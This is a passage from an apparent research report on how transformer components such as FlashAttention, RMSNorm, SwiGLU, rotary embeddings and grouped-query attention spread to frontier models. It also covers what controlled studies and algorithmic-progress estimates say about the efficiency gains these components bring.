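| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| 2 | July 2023 | H100 | 35% |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | Up to 75% |

The second version mainly divided the work better. The first gave each attention head to one of the A100 chip's 108 processors, which left many idle when there were few texts and heads to process. The second also split each text between processors. Within a processor, it gave each group of threads its own queries, so the groups no longer combined their partial results. Dao also removed some of the rescaling, because the A100 does ordinary arithmetic 16 times more slowly than matrix multiplication.

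The same code used only about a third of the newer H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) attributed this partly to the exponentials in the softmax. With heads of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the H100 performs matrix operations about 256 times as fast as exponentials. The exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications. Version 2 mostly did the two in sequence. Version 3 alternates two groups of threads, so that one computes its softmax while the other multiplies matrices. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations per second.

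Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, made the imbalance worse. According to the developers' post on *FlashAttention-4*, the B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but has no more units for exponentials. By the same arithmetic, the exponentials would now take slightly longer than the multiplications. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, March 2026) redesigned the algorithm for this chip. Later that year, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reported a further average gain of 7.3 percent on the B200, partly from replacing the running maximum with a fixed number where possible. But its forward pass was 1.5 percent slower with the mask that language models use.

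Nvidia's B300 chip computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes kernels for both chips. This removes much of the bottleneck that version 4 had to work around, so a kernel tuned for one chip may again be a poor fit for the next.

### From research code to PyTorch

Dao and colleagues released their code with the paper, and other programmers soon adapted it. Phil Tillet wrote a version in Triton, a simpler language for GPU programs, and Daniel Haziza wrote one for xformers, Meta's library of transformer parts. By July 2023 FlashAttention was also part of PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. PyTorch users could then use the faster method by calling a built-in attention function, without writing GPU code.

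| | FlashAttention |
|---|---|
| Publication date | May 2022 |
| First frontier use | July 2023 at the latest |
| Majority use | Probably 2023 or 2024 |

The second date is July 2023, when Dao said that FlashAttention was already in wide use for large-scale training. He didn't name a run, so the real date is probably earlier, and the gap is at most 14 months. The evidence for majority use is *Transformer++*, which lists FlashAttention-2 for three of its five open models from 2024 and, with a question mark, for LLaMA 3. It lists the fifth, Gemma 2, with ordinary attention.

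### Why the risk was low

With the same weights, FlashAttention gives the same outputs as standard attention, apart from rounding. Developers can check this in minutes by giving identical inputs to the old and new kernels. They can use FlashAttention with models trained without it, or switch to it in the middle of a training run and switch back if something goes wrong. By contrast, changing the feed-forward layer or sharing keys between heads produces a different model, and developers may learn only after an expensive training run whether it is worse. Being easy to test and reverse probably helped FlashAttention spread quickly.

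FlashAttention also makes smaller rounding errors than standard attention. Shah and colleagues compared the outputs of several kernels with a high-precision calculation, using random inputs with a few very large values. The typical error was 0.00032 for standard attention in two-byte numbers and 0.00019 for FlashAttention versions 2 and 3, which keep intermediate results in four bytes.

The argument is weaker when developers also reduce the precision of the numbers. Version 3 has an optional one-byte mode that runs at close to 1,200 trillion operations per second on an H100, compared with at most 740 trillion in two bytes. A single large value can make one-byte numbers very inaccurate, because all the others must share its scale. Version 3 therefore gives each block its own scale and multiplies the queries and keys by a random orthogonal matrix *M*, which spreads large values over many entries.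 The scores stay the same because

$$(QM)(KM)^T = QMM^TK^T = QK^T$$

These measures reduced the error from 0.024 to 0.0091, which is still almost 50 times the error with two-byte numbers. Shah and colleagues left studying the effect on large training runs for later work. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines cases in which training with FlashAttention and low-precision numbers failed.

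### Kernels improved by AI

Writing a fast kernel takes weeks of specialist work, but a computer can check the result by comparing its outputs with those of an older kernel and measuring its speed. The task therefore suits AI systems that try many variations. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that its AlphaEvolve system had made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 percent faster. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. For this kernel, it changed low-level GPU instructions, which engineers usually leave to the compiler that translates their code for the chip.

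A faster kernel speeds up a model only in proportion to the time the model spends in it. If attention took up a fifth of the running time, the improved kernel would save about 5 percent overall. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel in Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, so that kernel must have accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. The reported figures are Google's own, and the attention kernel's speedup of "up to" 32.5 percent is the best case.

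*AVO* (2026) applies AI agents to the same kind of search on Blackwell chips. It treats FlashAttention-4 as the state of the art and notes that improving it requires deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and measurement.

### Designs that fit the available kernels

Dao and colleagues acknowledged that every new form of attention would need its own kernel, which takes considerable effort to write in a low-level language. A model with a new attention formula may therefore run several times more slowly than a standard one, even if it does less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues also cited a related problem, which is that developers rarely use special types of matrices that save arithmetic in theory, because chips and software are so well optimized for ordinary matrix multiplication. Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for this effect, in which an idea can succeed because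 it suits the available hardware and software.

How easily a design fits an existing kernel depends on where it changes the computation:

| Change | Where it acts | Fits a basic FlashAttention kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings, QK-norm | Queries and keys, before attention | Yes |
| Grouped-query attention | Which keys and values each head reads | With a small change |
| ALiBi, capped scores | The scores, in the middle of attention | No, someone must add the step |

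This, along with new methods for extending their context, may have given rotary embeddings an advantage over ALiBi in 2023. FlashAttention also supported grouped-query attention early: version 2 could run it without copying the shared keys, two months after Ainslie and colleagues published it.

Gemma 2, the exception in *Transformer++*, is the only one of the five models listed as capping its attention scores. Capping passes each score through a tanh curve so that it can't exceed a limit, and a kernel without this step would give wrong results. That may explain why Gemma 2 is the exception, although the entry might describe only the public code and not how Google trained the model.

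Kernels also influence the choice of head size. Dao tuned FlashAttention-2 by hand for each head size, and he and Shah and colleagues tested speed only on heads of 64, 128 or 256 numbers. Latent attention in DeepSeek-V3 compares 192 numbers per head but averages values of only 128, so a kernel written for equal sizes needs changes. A large laboratory can write its own kernels for such a design, but a small team usually has to choose from existing ones.

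Triton was meant to make kernels easier to write, but the kernels were somewhat slower at first. On the H100, FlashAttention-3 ran about 1.5 times as fast as a Triton version of FlashAttention-2. The difference seems to be shrinking, since a kernel that Stashuk and colleagues wrote in an extension of Triton outperformed FlashAttention-4 on average.

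## How fast each component spread, and why most proposals did not

Most of the seven components took between half a year and two and a half years to go from a first description to a frontier-scale run. The table collects the dates from each component's section. Multi-query attention has its own row because its history differs from grouped-query attention's. Gaps are in months from publication. Majority use has no exact date, so its gap is a range based on the earliest and latest plausible months.

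| Component | Published | First documented frontier use | Gap | Majority use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-layer normalization | September 2018 | May 2020 (GPT-3) | 20 | 2020–2022 | 16–51 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | December 2021 (Gopher) | 26 | 2023 or early 2024 | 39–53 |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | April 2022 (PaLM) | 29 | Never | – |
| Gated feed-forward layers | February 2020 | January 2022 (LaMDA) | 23 | 2023 | 35–46 |
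| Rotary embeddings | February 2021 | April 2022 (PaLM) | 14 | 2023 | 23–34 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | February 2023 (LLaMA, in part) | 9 | 2023 or 2024 | 8–31 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | November 2023 at the latest (Falcon-180B) | 6 or less | 2024 | 8–19 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | None (DeepSeek-V3 came close in December 2024) | 7, if V3 counts | Not by October 2026 | Over 29 |

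FlashAttention had reached frontier scale by February 2023, five months before Dao reported in July that it was in wide use. According to *LLaMA*, Meta trained its models with an attention program from the xformers library that used FlashAttention's backward pass. The forward pass followed the earlier method of Rabe and Staats. By the 6*ND* estimate, the largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over a fifth of PaLM's compute. That was enough to count as frontier scale at the time, one month before GPT-4.

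Pre-layer normalization probably reached majority use near the early end of its range. Narang, Fedus and colleagues wrote in early 2021 that all current transformer implementations had adopted it, which would make the gap to majority use at most 29 months.

### Whether the gaps became shorter

Components introduced from 2018 to early 2020 took 20 to 29 months to reach the frontier, and later ones took 14 months or less. Much of this apparent acceleration may be an artifact of the dates.

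RMSNorm, multi-query attention, gated layers and rotary embeddings came out over 16 months. All four first appeared in frontier models within five months of each other, in Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM. No documented frontier-scale run used any of them in the 19 months between GPT-3 and Gopher. Because their adoption depended on the same few training runs, the component published last was bound to have the shortest gap between publication and adoption.

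The short gaps since 2023 show that a component can spread in less than a year, but they are weak evidence that this has become typical. A component from 2023 or 2024 can only be on this list if it spread quickly, because one that takes four years would not have spread yet. The six months for grouped-query attention also cover only the last refinement of an idea from 2019, and DeepSeek could use latent attention without waiting for anyone else to try it.

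### Cost, need and available code

Ease of programming explains little of these differences. Pre-layer normalization only reorders existing operations, and RMSNorm is simpler than the layer normalization it replaced, yet they took 20 and 26 months to reach frontier scale. Latent attention is probably the hardest of the seven to implement, and it came close to that scale in seven months.

The cost of a failed training run probably mattered more. FlashAttention carries almost no risk of one, since developers can compare its outputs with those of the old program. Grouped-query attention could also be tested without a full training run, because Ainslie and colleagues had shown how to convert a finished model to it with 5 percent of the original training compute. Both spread quickly. RMSNorm and gated layers had no comparable shortcut, so a laboratory had to do a large run to find out whether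 they worked at that size.

Differences in need also fit the record fairly well. RMSNorm and gated layers modestly improved models that already trained properly, and took about three years or more to reach majority use. Grouped queries and FlashAttention addressed memory and speed problems that got worse as texts grew longer, and took between 8 and 31 months. Multi-query attention addressed the same memory problem in 2019, before most laboratories faced it. Latent attention helps test this explanation because it shrinks the cache further than eight shared heads do, but grouped queries had already solved enough of the problem for most developers.

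Public code helped in at least two cases. EleutherAI's code and tests made it easy for other developers to try rotary embeddings, which then spread faster than anything published before them. FlashAttention reached many users through xformers and PyTorch. But code alone did not ensure fast adoption. Pre-layer normalization was available in two public libraries before any paper described it, and its first documented frontier use still came about two years later.

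None of these three explanations accounts for why RMSNorm, gated layers and rotary embeddings all became the majority choice in about 2023, as the table shows. The components came out in 2019, 2020 and 2021 respectively, were tested by different people and solved different problems.

### PaLM and LLaMA as bundles

Researchers published the components one at a time, but developers often adopted several together. PaLM is the clearest early case. Google's 2022 model was the first documented frontier-scale run with rotary embeddings, with multi-query attention and with the SwiGLU form of gating. *Transformer models* lists further changes in the same model:

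- It computed attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel from the same input, instead of one after the other.
- It used the same matrix for the embeddings and for the output scores.
- It had no bias terms.
- Its vocabulary had 256,000 tokens.

Google published this design but not the model's weights, so outsiders could use PaLM only through Google's service. Other developers did not copy the whole design. The comparison tables in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) include two large open models from the same year as PaLM, Meta's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. The table below compares them with PaLM, Gopher and LLaMA. All the models in the table normalize before each layer.

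| Model | Normalization | Feed-forward function | Positions | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | RMSNorm | GELU | Relative | Separate for each head |
| PaLM (2022) | Layer normalization | SwiGLU | Rotary | One shared set |
| OPT (2022) | Layer normalization | ReLU | Learned absolute | Separate for each head |
| BLOOM (2022) | Layer normalization | GELU | ALiBi | Separate for each head |
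| LLaMA (2023) | RMSNorm | SwiGLU | Rotary | Separate for each head |
| Llama 3 (2024) | RMSNorm | SwiGLU | Rotary | Shared in groups |

The three models from 2022 each used a different feed-forward function and a different way of encoding position. OPT even went back to the ReLU of the original 2017 transformer. So there was no standard design for LLaMA to adopt.

Meta relied on other laboratories' experience when it chose parts from earlier models for LLaMA. The LLaMA paper cites GPT-3 as the inspiration for pre-layer normalization, PaLM for SwiGLU and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo line for rotary embeddings. It gives at most a few words of explanation for each choice and describes no experiments comparing these parts with alternatives. Its list of changes does not include PaLM's multi-query attention or parallel layers.

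### LLaMA's part in the agreement after 2023

LLaMA became attractive for reasons that had little to do with its components. Meta trained the smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 150 tokens per parameter, more than seven times Chinchilla's ratio. Longer training costs more, but the resulting smaller model is cheaper to use. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size, and it could run on a single GPU. Meta also used only publicly available training data and released the models to researchers. *Cabrita* (2023), a project on adapting models to languages other than English, identifies the quantity of training data as LLaMA's main distinction.

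A developer who wanted results similar to Llama's had good reason to start from its whole design, whether or not each part contributed much. *TinyLlama* explicitly follows Llama in using pre-layer normalization and SwiGLU. *Cabrita* used Open-LLaMA, an openly licensed model built with the same recipe, because Meta's license allowed only research use. *PaPaformer* (2025) attributes the design's wide adoption to its competitive performance and the openly available information about it. Using the exact design probably also saved work, since existing programs for running and adapting Llama needed few changes.

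The timing, the earlier variety and these statements make it likely that LLaMA explains much of the agreement, including why three components of different ages became standard in the same year. But Meta chose components that other labs had already used or recommended. Google had put gated layers and rotary embeddings into its largest models, DeepMind had put RMSNorm into its own, and the BLOOM team had recommended SwiGLU for future models four months before LLaMA appeared. Gating and rotary embeddings would probably have spread without Meta, though more slowly. This is less certain for RMSNorm, because its advantage was only a few percent of running time, and good programming could reduce even that.

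Later models show developers deviating where they had a reason. Google's Gemma uses GELU in its gates, and OLMo 2 moved the normalization and kept separate keys and values. Grouped-query attention was not part of the first LLaMA at all, so the agreement on it needs another explanation, though Llama 2 and Llama 3 certainly helped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists eight key-value heads for four models with very different numbers of query heads:

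| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 96 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 | 8 |

Meta originally chose eight to match its eight-chip servers. That reason doesn't apply to the smallest model, whose weights take up about 16 GB and fit on one chip. Eight may have become a convention that developers keep because it works.

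DeepSeek-V3 has since become a second bundle. Raschka finds that Kimi K2 has essentially the same architecture, with more experts and fewer attention heads. Mistral 3 Large, from December 2025, also uses V3's architecture, but with half as many experts, each twice as large. He suspects that Mistral trained it from scratch, because it uses Mistral's own tokenizer. Both developers got latent attention as part of V3's design, while many who kept their own designs also kept grouped queries. This suggests that developers may accept a complicated component more readily when it comes as part of a complete model that they know works.

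### Dozens of modifications in one codebase

The components in the table are a small fraction of what researchers proposed. In 2021, Narang and colleagues asked why so few proposals had caught on. They reimplemented over 40 modifications in one codebase at Google and trained each with the same data and settings. The baseline was a T5-style encoder-decoder model with 223 million parameters, pre-layer normalization and relative positions. Each full run covered about 34 billion tokens. They tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

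To measure chance variation, they also ran the first eighth of training five times for each design. The baseline's loss at that point had a standard deviation of only 0.005.

Their results list 51 variants, counting different versions of one idea separately. Fifteen had a lower final loss than the baseline's 1.838, and most of those differences were small. Eight improved it by more than 0.02:

| Modification | Final loss | Parameters |
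|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 1,100 million |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 648 million |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 223 million |
| GEGLU | 1.792 | 223 million |
| Bilinear | 1.798 | 223 million |
| Product key memory | 1.798 | 421 million |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | 223 million |
| GLU | 1.814 | 223 million |

Five of the eight are versions of the gated feed-forward layer. The other three add many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Switch Transformer is a kind of mixture of experts, an approach that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 later used. RMSNorm just missed this cutoff with a loss of 1.821. It trained 5 percent faster than layer normalization, in line with the savings that Zhang and Sennrich had measured.

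More ambitious changes mostly did worse. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by an automated search, had a loss of 1.863. Replacing attention with convolutions, which combine only neighbouring tokens, gave losses of 1.989 and 2.047. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same block at every layer, used almost four times as much computation as the baseline and still had a loss of 2.053.

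Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the many failures. They doubted that their codebase was too unusual, since it had produced some of the best models of the time, or that their tasks were unrepresentative. To check for programming errors, they wrote to the researchers who had proposed 12 of the techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

Unsuitable training settings were a more plausible explanation for the poor results. Of 25 configurations tried for the Universal Transformer, only two beat the first attempt. After an eighth of the training, the best had a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.40 for the first attempt and 2.182 for the baseline. One case can't show whether tuning would help the other proposals, but it does show that tuning may not be enough.

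They therefore favoured the remaining explanation, that many modifications help only in the codebase and on the tasks their inventors developed them for. Several of the successful ones had originated in the codebase used for the comparison. Shazeer had also first tested gated layers on T5, so their success is weaker evidence that they help in other settings than it seems.

Narang and colleagues also argued that modifications that transferred easily would have spread more widely. SwiGLU and RMSNorm are evidence against this, because both passed their test in early 2021 but neither became the majority choice for about two more years. A change that works well may not spread until someone puts it in a model that others want to copy.

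### The repeat of 2026

Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) reported a similar test with newer modifications and larger models. It compared 19 changes with a LLaMA-type baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline used RMSNorm, rotary embeddings, SwiGLU and grouped queries, the design that had prevailed by 2023. Each model was trained on 23 billion tokens with identical settings. The main measure was the average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

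Three baseline runs that differed only in their random seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. Their standard deviation of 0.21 points served as the noise floor, and Zhao and colleagues consider that any gain below about 0.5 points could be due to chance. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven were too close to the baseline to distinguish from it. The table shows all six that improved on the baseline and some of the others, in points relative to the baseline.

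| Modification | What it changes | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward addition | +0.67 | Diverged |
| QK-norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich norm | Normalizes on both sides of each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | Replaces SwiGLU | +0.49 | +0.93 |
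| Selective attention | Lets some heads reduce the scores in others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-norm with GEGLU | Combines two changes | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| GEGLU | Replaces SwiGLU | +0.05 | Not tried |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second residual stream | −2.03 | Diverged |
| Attention Residuals | Lets layers choose which earlier layers to read | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces the softmax | −16.12 | −18.03 |

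If none of 19 changes had any effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would still give at least one false positive 62 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a threshold 19 times as strict, and only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements.

Even this calculation may be generous, because it treats the noise level as exactly known, although it comes from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds and used a test that allows for this uncertainty, which gave a 0.53 percent probability of such a difference by chance. Multiplied by 19, that is about 10 percent, so not even Softpick clearly passes this stricter test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the repeated runs changed the order of the training text. If they didn't, the real noise could be larger.

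Zhao and colleagues attempted 13 runs with 3 billion parameters, one for the baseline and one for each of 12 modifications. Three modifications diverged. Of the nine that finished, the seven promising ones still beat the baseline, and the two failures were still far behind. But the baseline was run only once, and a low score by chance would make all seven look better than they are. HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Its feed-forward half uses the post-norm arrangement of 2017, which Xiong and colleagues had already found to be unstable.

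Loss, the error in predicting text, did not always reveal a failure. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its test score was 16 points lower. A comparison by loss, such as the ranking of the 2021 results above, could miss such a failure.

Adoption partly matches these results. QK-norm and normalization on both sides are common in recent open models, and Nvidia uses squared ReLU. But DeepSeek adopted a form of hyper-connections and Kimi's developers proposed Attention Residuals, and both methods did badly in these tests. The tested hyper-connections were a simplified version without the learned mixing of streams before each layer, so this result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's design. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may help only in much larger models.

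The paper, a recent preprint, makes some errors about other models. It says PaLM used squared ReLU, but *LLaMA* and *Transformer models* both list SwiGLU for PaLM. It also attributes GEGLU with QK-norm to Llama 3, which uses SwiGLU. These errors don't affect the paper's measurements.

### Useful changes that the tests would miss

Both studies used fixed training settings, which favours the baseline because developers had refined those settings around the standard design. Narang and colleagues replied that a truly useful change should not depend on careful tuning. That standard is reasonable for a developer choosing parts for an expensive run, but less suitable for judging the best a modification could achieve.

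A larger limitation is that both studies mainly tested whether changes improved predictions or test scores at similar training compute. Grouped-query attention would probably have failed that test, because its quality is about the same as full attention's or slightly worse. Latent attention might have shown no clear difference, and FlashAttention would have given the same results as ordinary attention apart from rounding. Yet grouped queries and FlashAttention spread faster than almost anything else in the table. The studies show that most proposals don't make models better, but they don't establish how many would make models more efficient to run.

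The tests were also small. Each 1.2-billion-parameter run used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate, less than 1/290,000 of the 2026 threshold for frontier scale. Small tests can understate the benefit of a change that becomes more useful with scale, as SwiGLU did in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's tests.

### Secrecy and survivors

Secrecy at closed laboratories can make the gap between a component's publication and its adoption look longer than it was. For example, xAI did not release the weights of Grok 2.5, its flagship model in 2024, until 2025. Raschka calls the release a rare look at a real production system, and the model's design was fairly standard. OpenAI's GPT-OSS also has familiar components, but he thinks OpenAI probably built it specially for open release, so it is poor evidence of what GPT-4 contained.

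The problem has grown since 2022. Google published PaLM's design in detail, but OpenAI has not done so for GPT-4 or its successors. Recent components could therefore have reached frontier models even sooner than the table shows. The dates of majority use also reflect only models with published designs, and copying from LLaMA was probably most common among those models.

The seven components in this report were chosen because they succeeded or came close, so they make adoption look faster and more certain than it was for a typical proposal. ALiBi is an example of what this selection leaves out. It appeared in August 2021 and was in BLOOM by the end of 2022. It took at most 16 months to reach the frontier, less than RMSNorm or gated layers, but most developers then chose rotary embeddings. PaLM's parallel layers also reached the frontier but did not become part of the LLaMA design.

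Few of the changes tested in controlled studies succeeded. In 2021, eight of 51 variants clearly lowered the loss, and five of those eight were versions of one idea. In 2026, at most two of 19 changes passed the corrected test. Both studies covered only ideas prominent enough for someone to reprogram, so the success rate among all published proposals is probably lower.

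## How much the components add up to

Controlled experiments suggest that changes to the transformer's design since 2017 have reduced the training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 1.3 to 4, not counting mixture-of-experts layers. All of these experiments were small. The best-known estimate of progress in training methods over a similar period is a factor of 22,000. Most of the difference seems to come from the invention of the transformer itself and from better training data, and some of it may be an artifact of how researchers measure progress.

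### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a model of the old design reaches a certain loss after 10²⁰ FLOP of training, and a model of the new design reaches the same loss after 5 × 10¹⁹. The new design then has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

This factor can differ between small and large models, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function *f* of the training budget. Training the new design with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP gives the same performance as training the old design with *C* FLOP. A small-scale test shows what a change would be worth in a frontier-scale run if *f* is constant, but it can be badly misleading if *f* varies with the budget.

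Researchers often multiply the gains of separate changes, so that gains of 2x and 3x make 6x. This is correct only if the changes don't interact.

### The estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the loss to a formula in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for more every year:

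$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{at})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{bt})^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *t* is the time in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training data, or measure most individual innovations. They did estimate a 7.2-fold gain for the transformer over earlier designs, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

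Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out a further problem. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, but some are ahead, and this may affect how much data and compute they use. If the leaders use more data, the formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the formula overestimates progress.

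Whitfill found some evidence that the 22,000-fold estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a time trend divided by β, so the smaller value makes progress look about nine times as fast. Dividing the yearly growth rate by nine reduces the total to its ninth root, so if the same correction held for model size as well as data, the total would fall from 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill calls the correction a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons.

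### Testing the parts separately

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000 by measuring individual changes. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each addition | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm before each layer | Layer normalization before each layer | 1.09 |
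| Rotary embeddings | Sinusoids | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Various learning-rate schedules | One another | Under 1.05 |

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, so it is part of the training method, not the block. The figure for rotary embeddings is close to the gain of about 1.3 over learned positions that EleutherAI found in its larger tests. Gundlach and colleagues consider their SwiGLU result consistent with Shazeer's.

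The combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues went back to the older normalization, position encoding, feed-forward function and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the individual results gives a predicted gain of 3.55 for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33. They suspect that parts from the same period work better together, so putting a single old part into a modern model does more harm than that part did in its original setting.

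The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7, so the combined gain is uncertain by a factor of two even in this small experiment.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with somewhat larger models. They trained GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each version needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

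| Change | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

In this test the gains nearly multiplied, since 1.42 × 1.35 is 1.92 and the measured combined gain was 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues describe layer normalization and rotary embeddings as useful at every scale, but their combined gain roughly halved when the model doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The result for multi-query attention at the larger size is also doubtful. The model using it finished with a slightly lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition its gain should have been at least 1.

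### Gains that grow with scale

Small changes like these can't explain a factor of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for changes whose value increases with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) are recurrent networks, and were the usual choice for language models before the transformer. For each design, they fitted the curve

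$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss that any model could reach on this text.

| Design | *A* | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Older transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

A larger exponent α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the later changes as constant. If the reported exponents were exact, the small difference between them would raise that gain to about 2 at 2023 budgets, but they are rounded, so this figure is very uncertain.

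The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening lead to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source of progress | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
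| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row shows the effect of switching from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to the advice in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The gap between the two recommendations widens as compute budgets grow, so the correction matters more for larger models.

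The first two rows account for 88 percent of the total. One is the invention of the whole design and the other is a decision about how large a model to train, so neither is a replaceable part of the block. The last row is roughly the product of 2 for mixture of experts and 1.3 for the later changes to the transformer. On the log scale, those later changes account for only about 3 percent of the total.

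### How far to trust the 3,360

The printed curves support the total only when the gain is calculated from the transformer's budget. By those curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match an older transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the paper's figure of 1,309 for the first two rows together. The gain is only about 230-fold when calculated from an LSTM budget of the same size.

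Both results come from the same two curves, and they differ because the gap between the curves widens with compute. The paper's formal definition starts from the old design's budget, which gives 230 and a total of about 600. Rounding in the printed figures could raise the 230 to about 400, but not to 1,309. The larger figure is the fairer one to compare with Ho and colleagues' 22,000, because theirs also describes how much extra compute the old methods would have needed.

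Gundlach and colleagues say that the components fall short of the estimated 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. They treat that estimate as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months for all eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, and the components would fall short by a factor of about 28.

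The extrapolation is also very long. The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6*ND* estimate, so the result depends on the curves staying straight over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

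The idea that gains can grow with scale is better supported than the exact total, and it makes yearly rates of progress hard to interpret because they depend on the baseline. If developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, their methods would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against the first transformers.

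### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scores a set of alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token, and only the highest-scoring few process the token. Each such layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to choose from. Every token uses eight of them, plus a separate expert that all tokens share.

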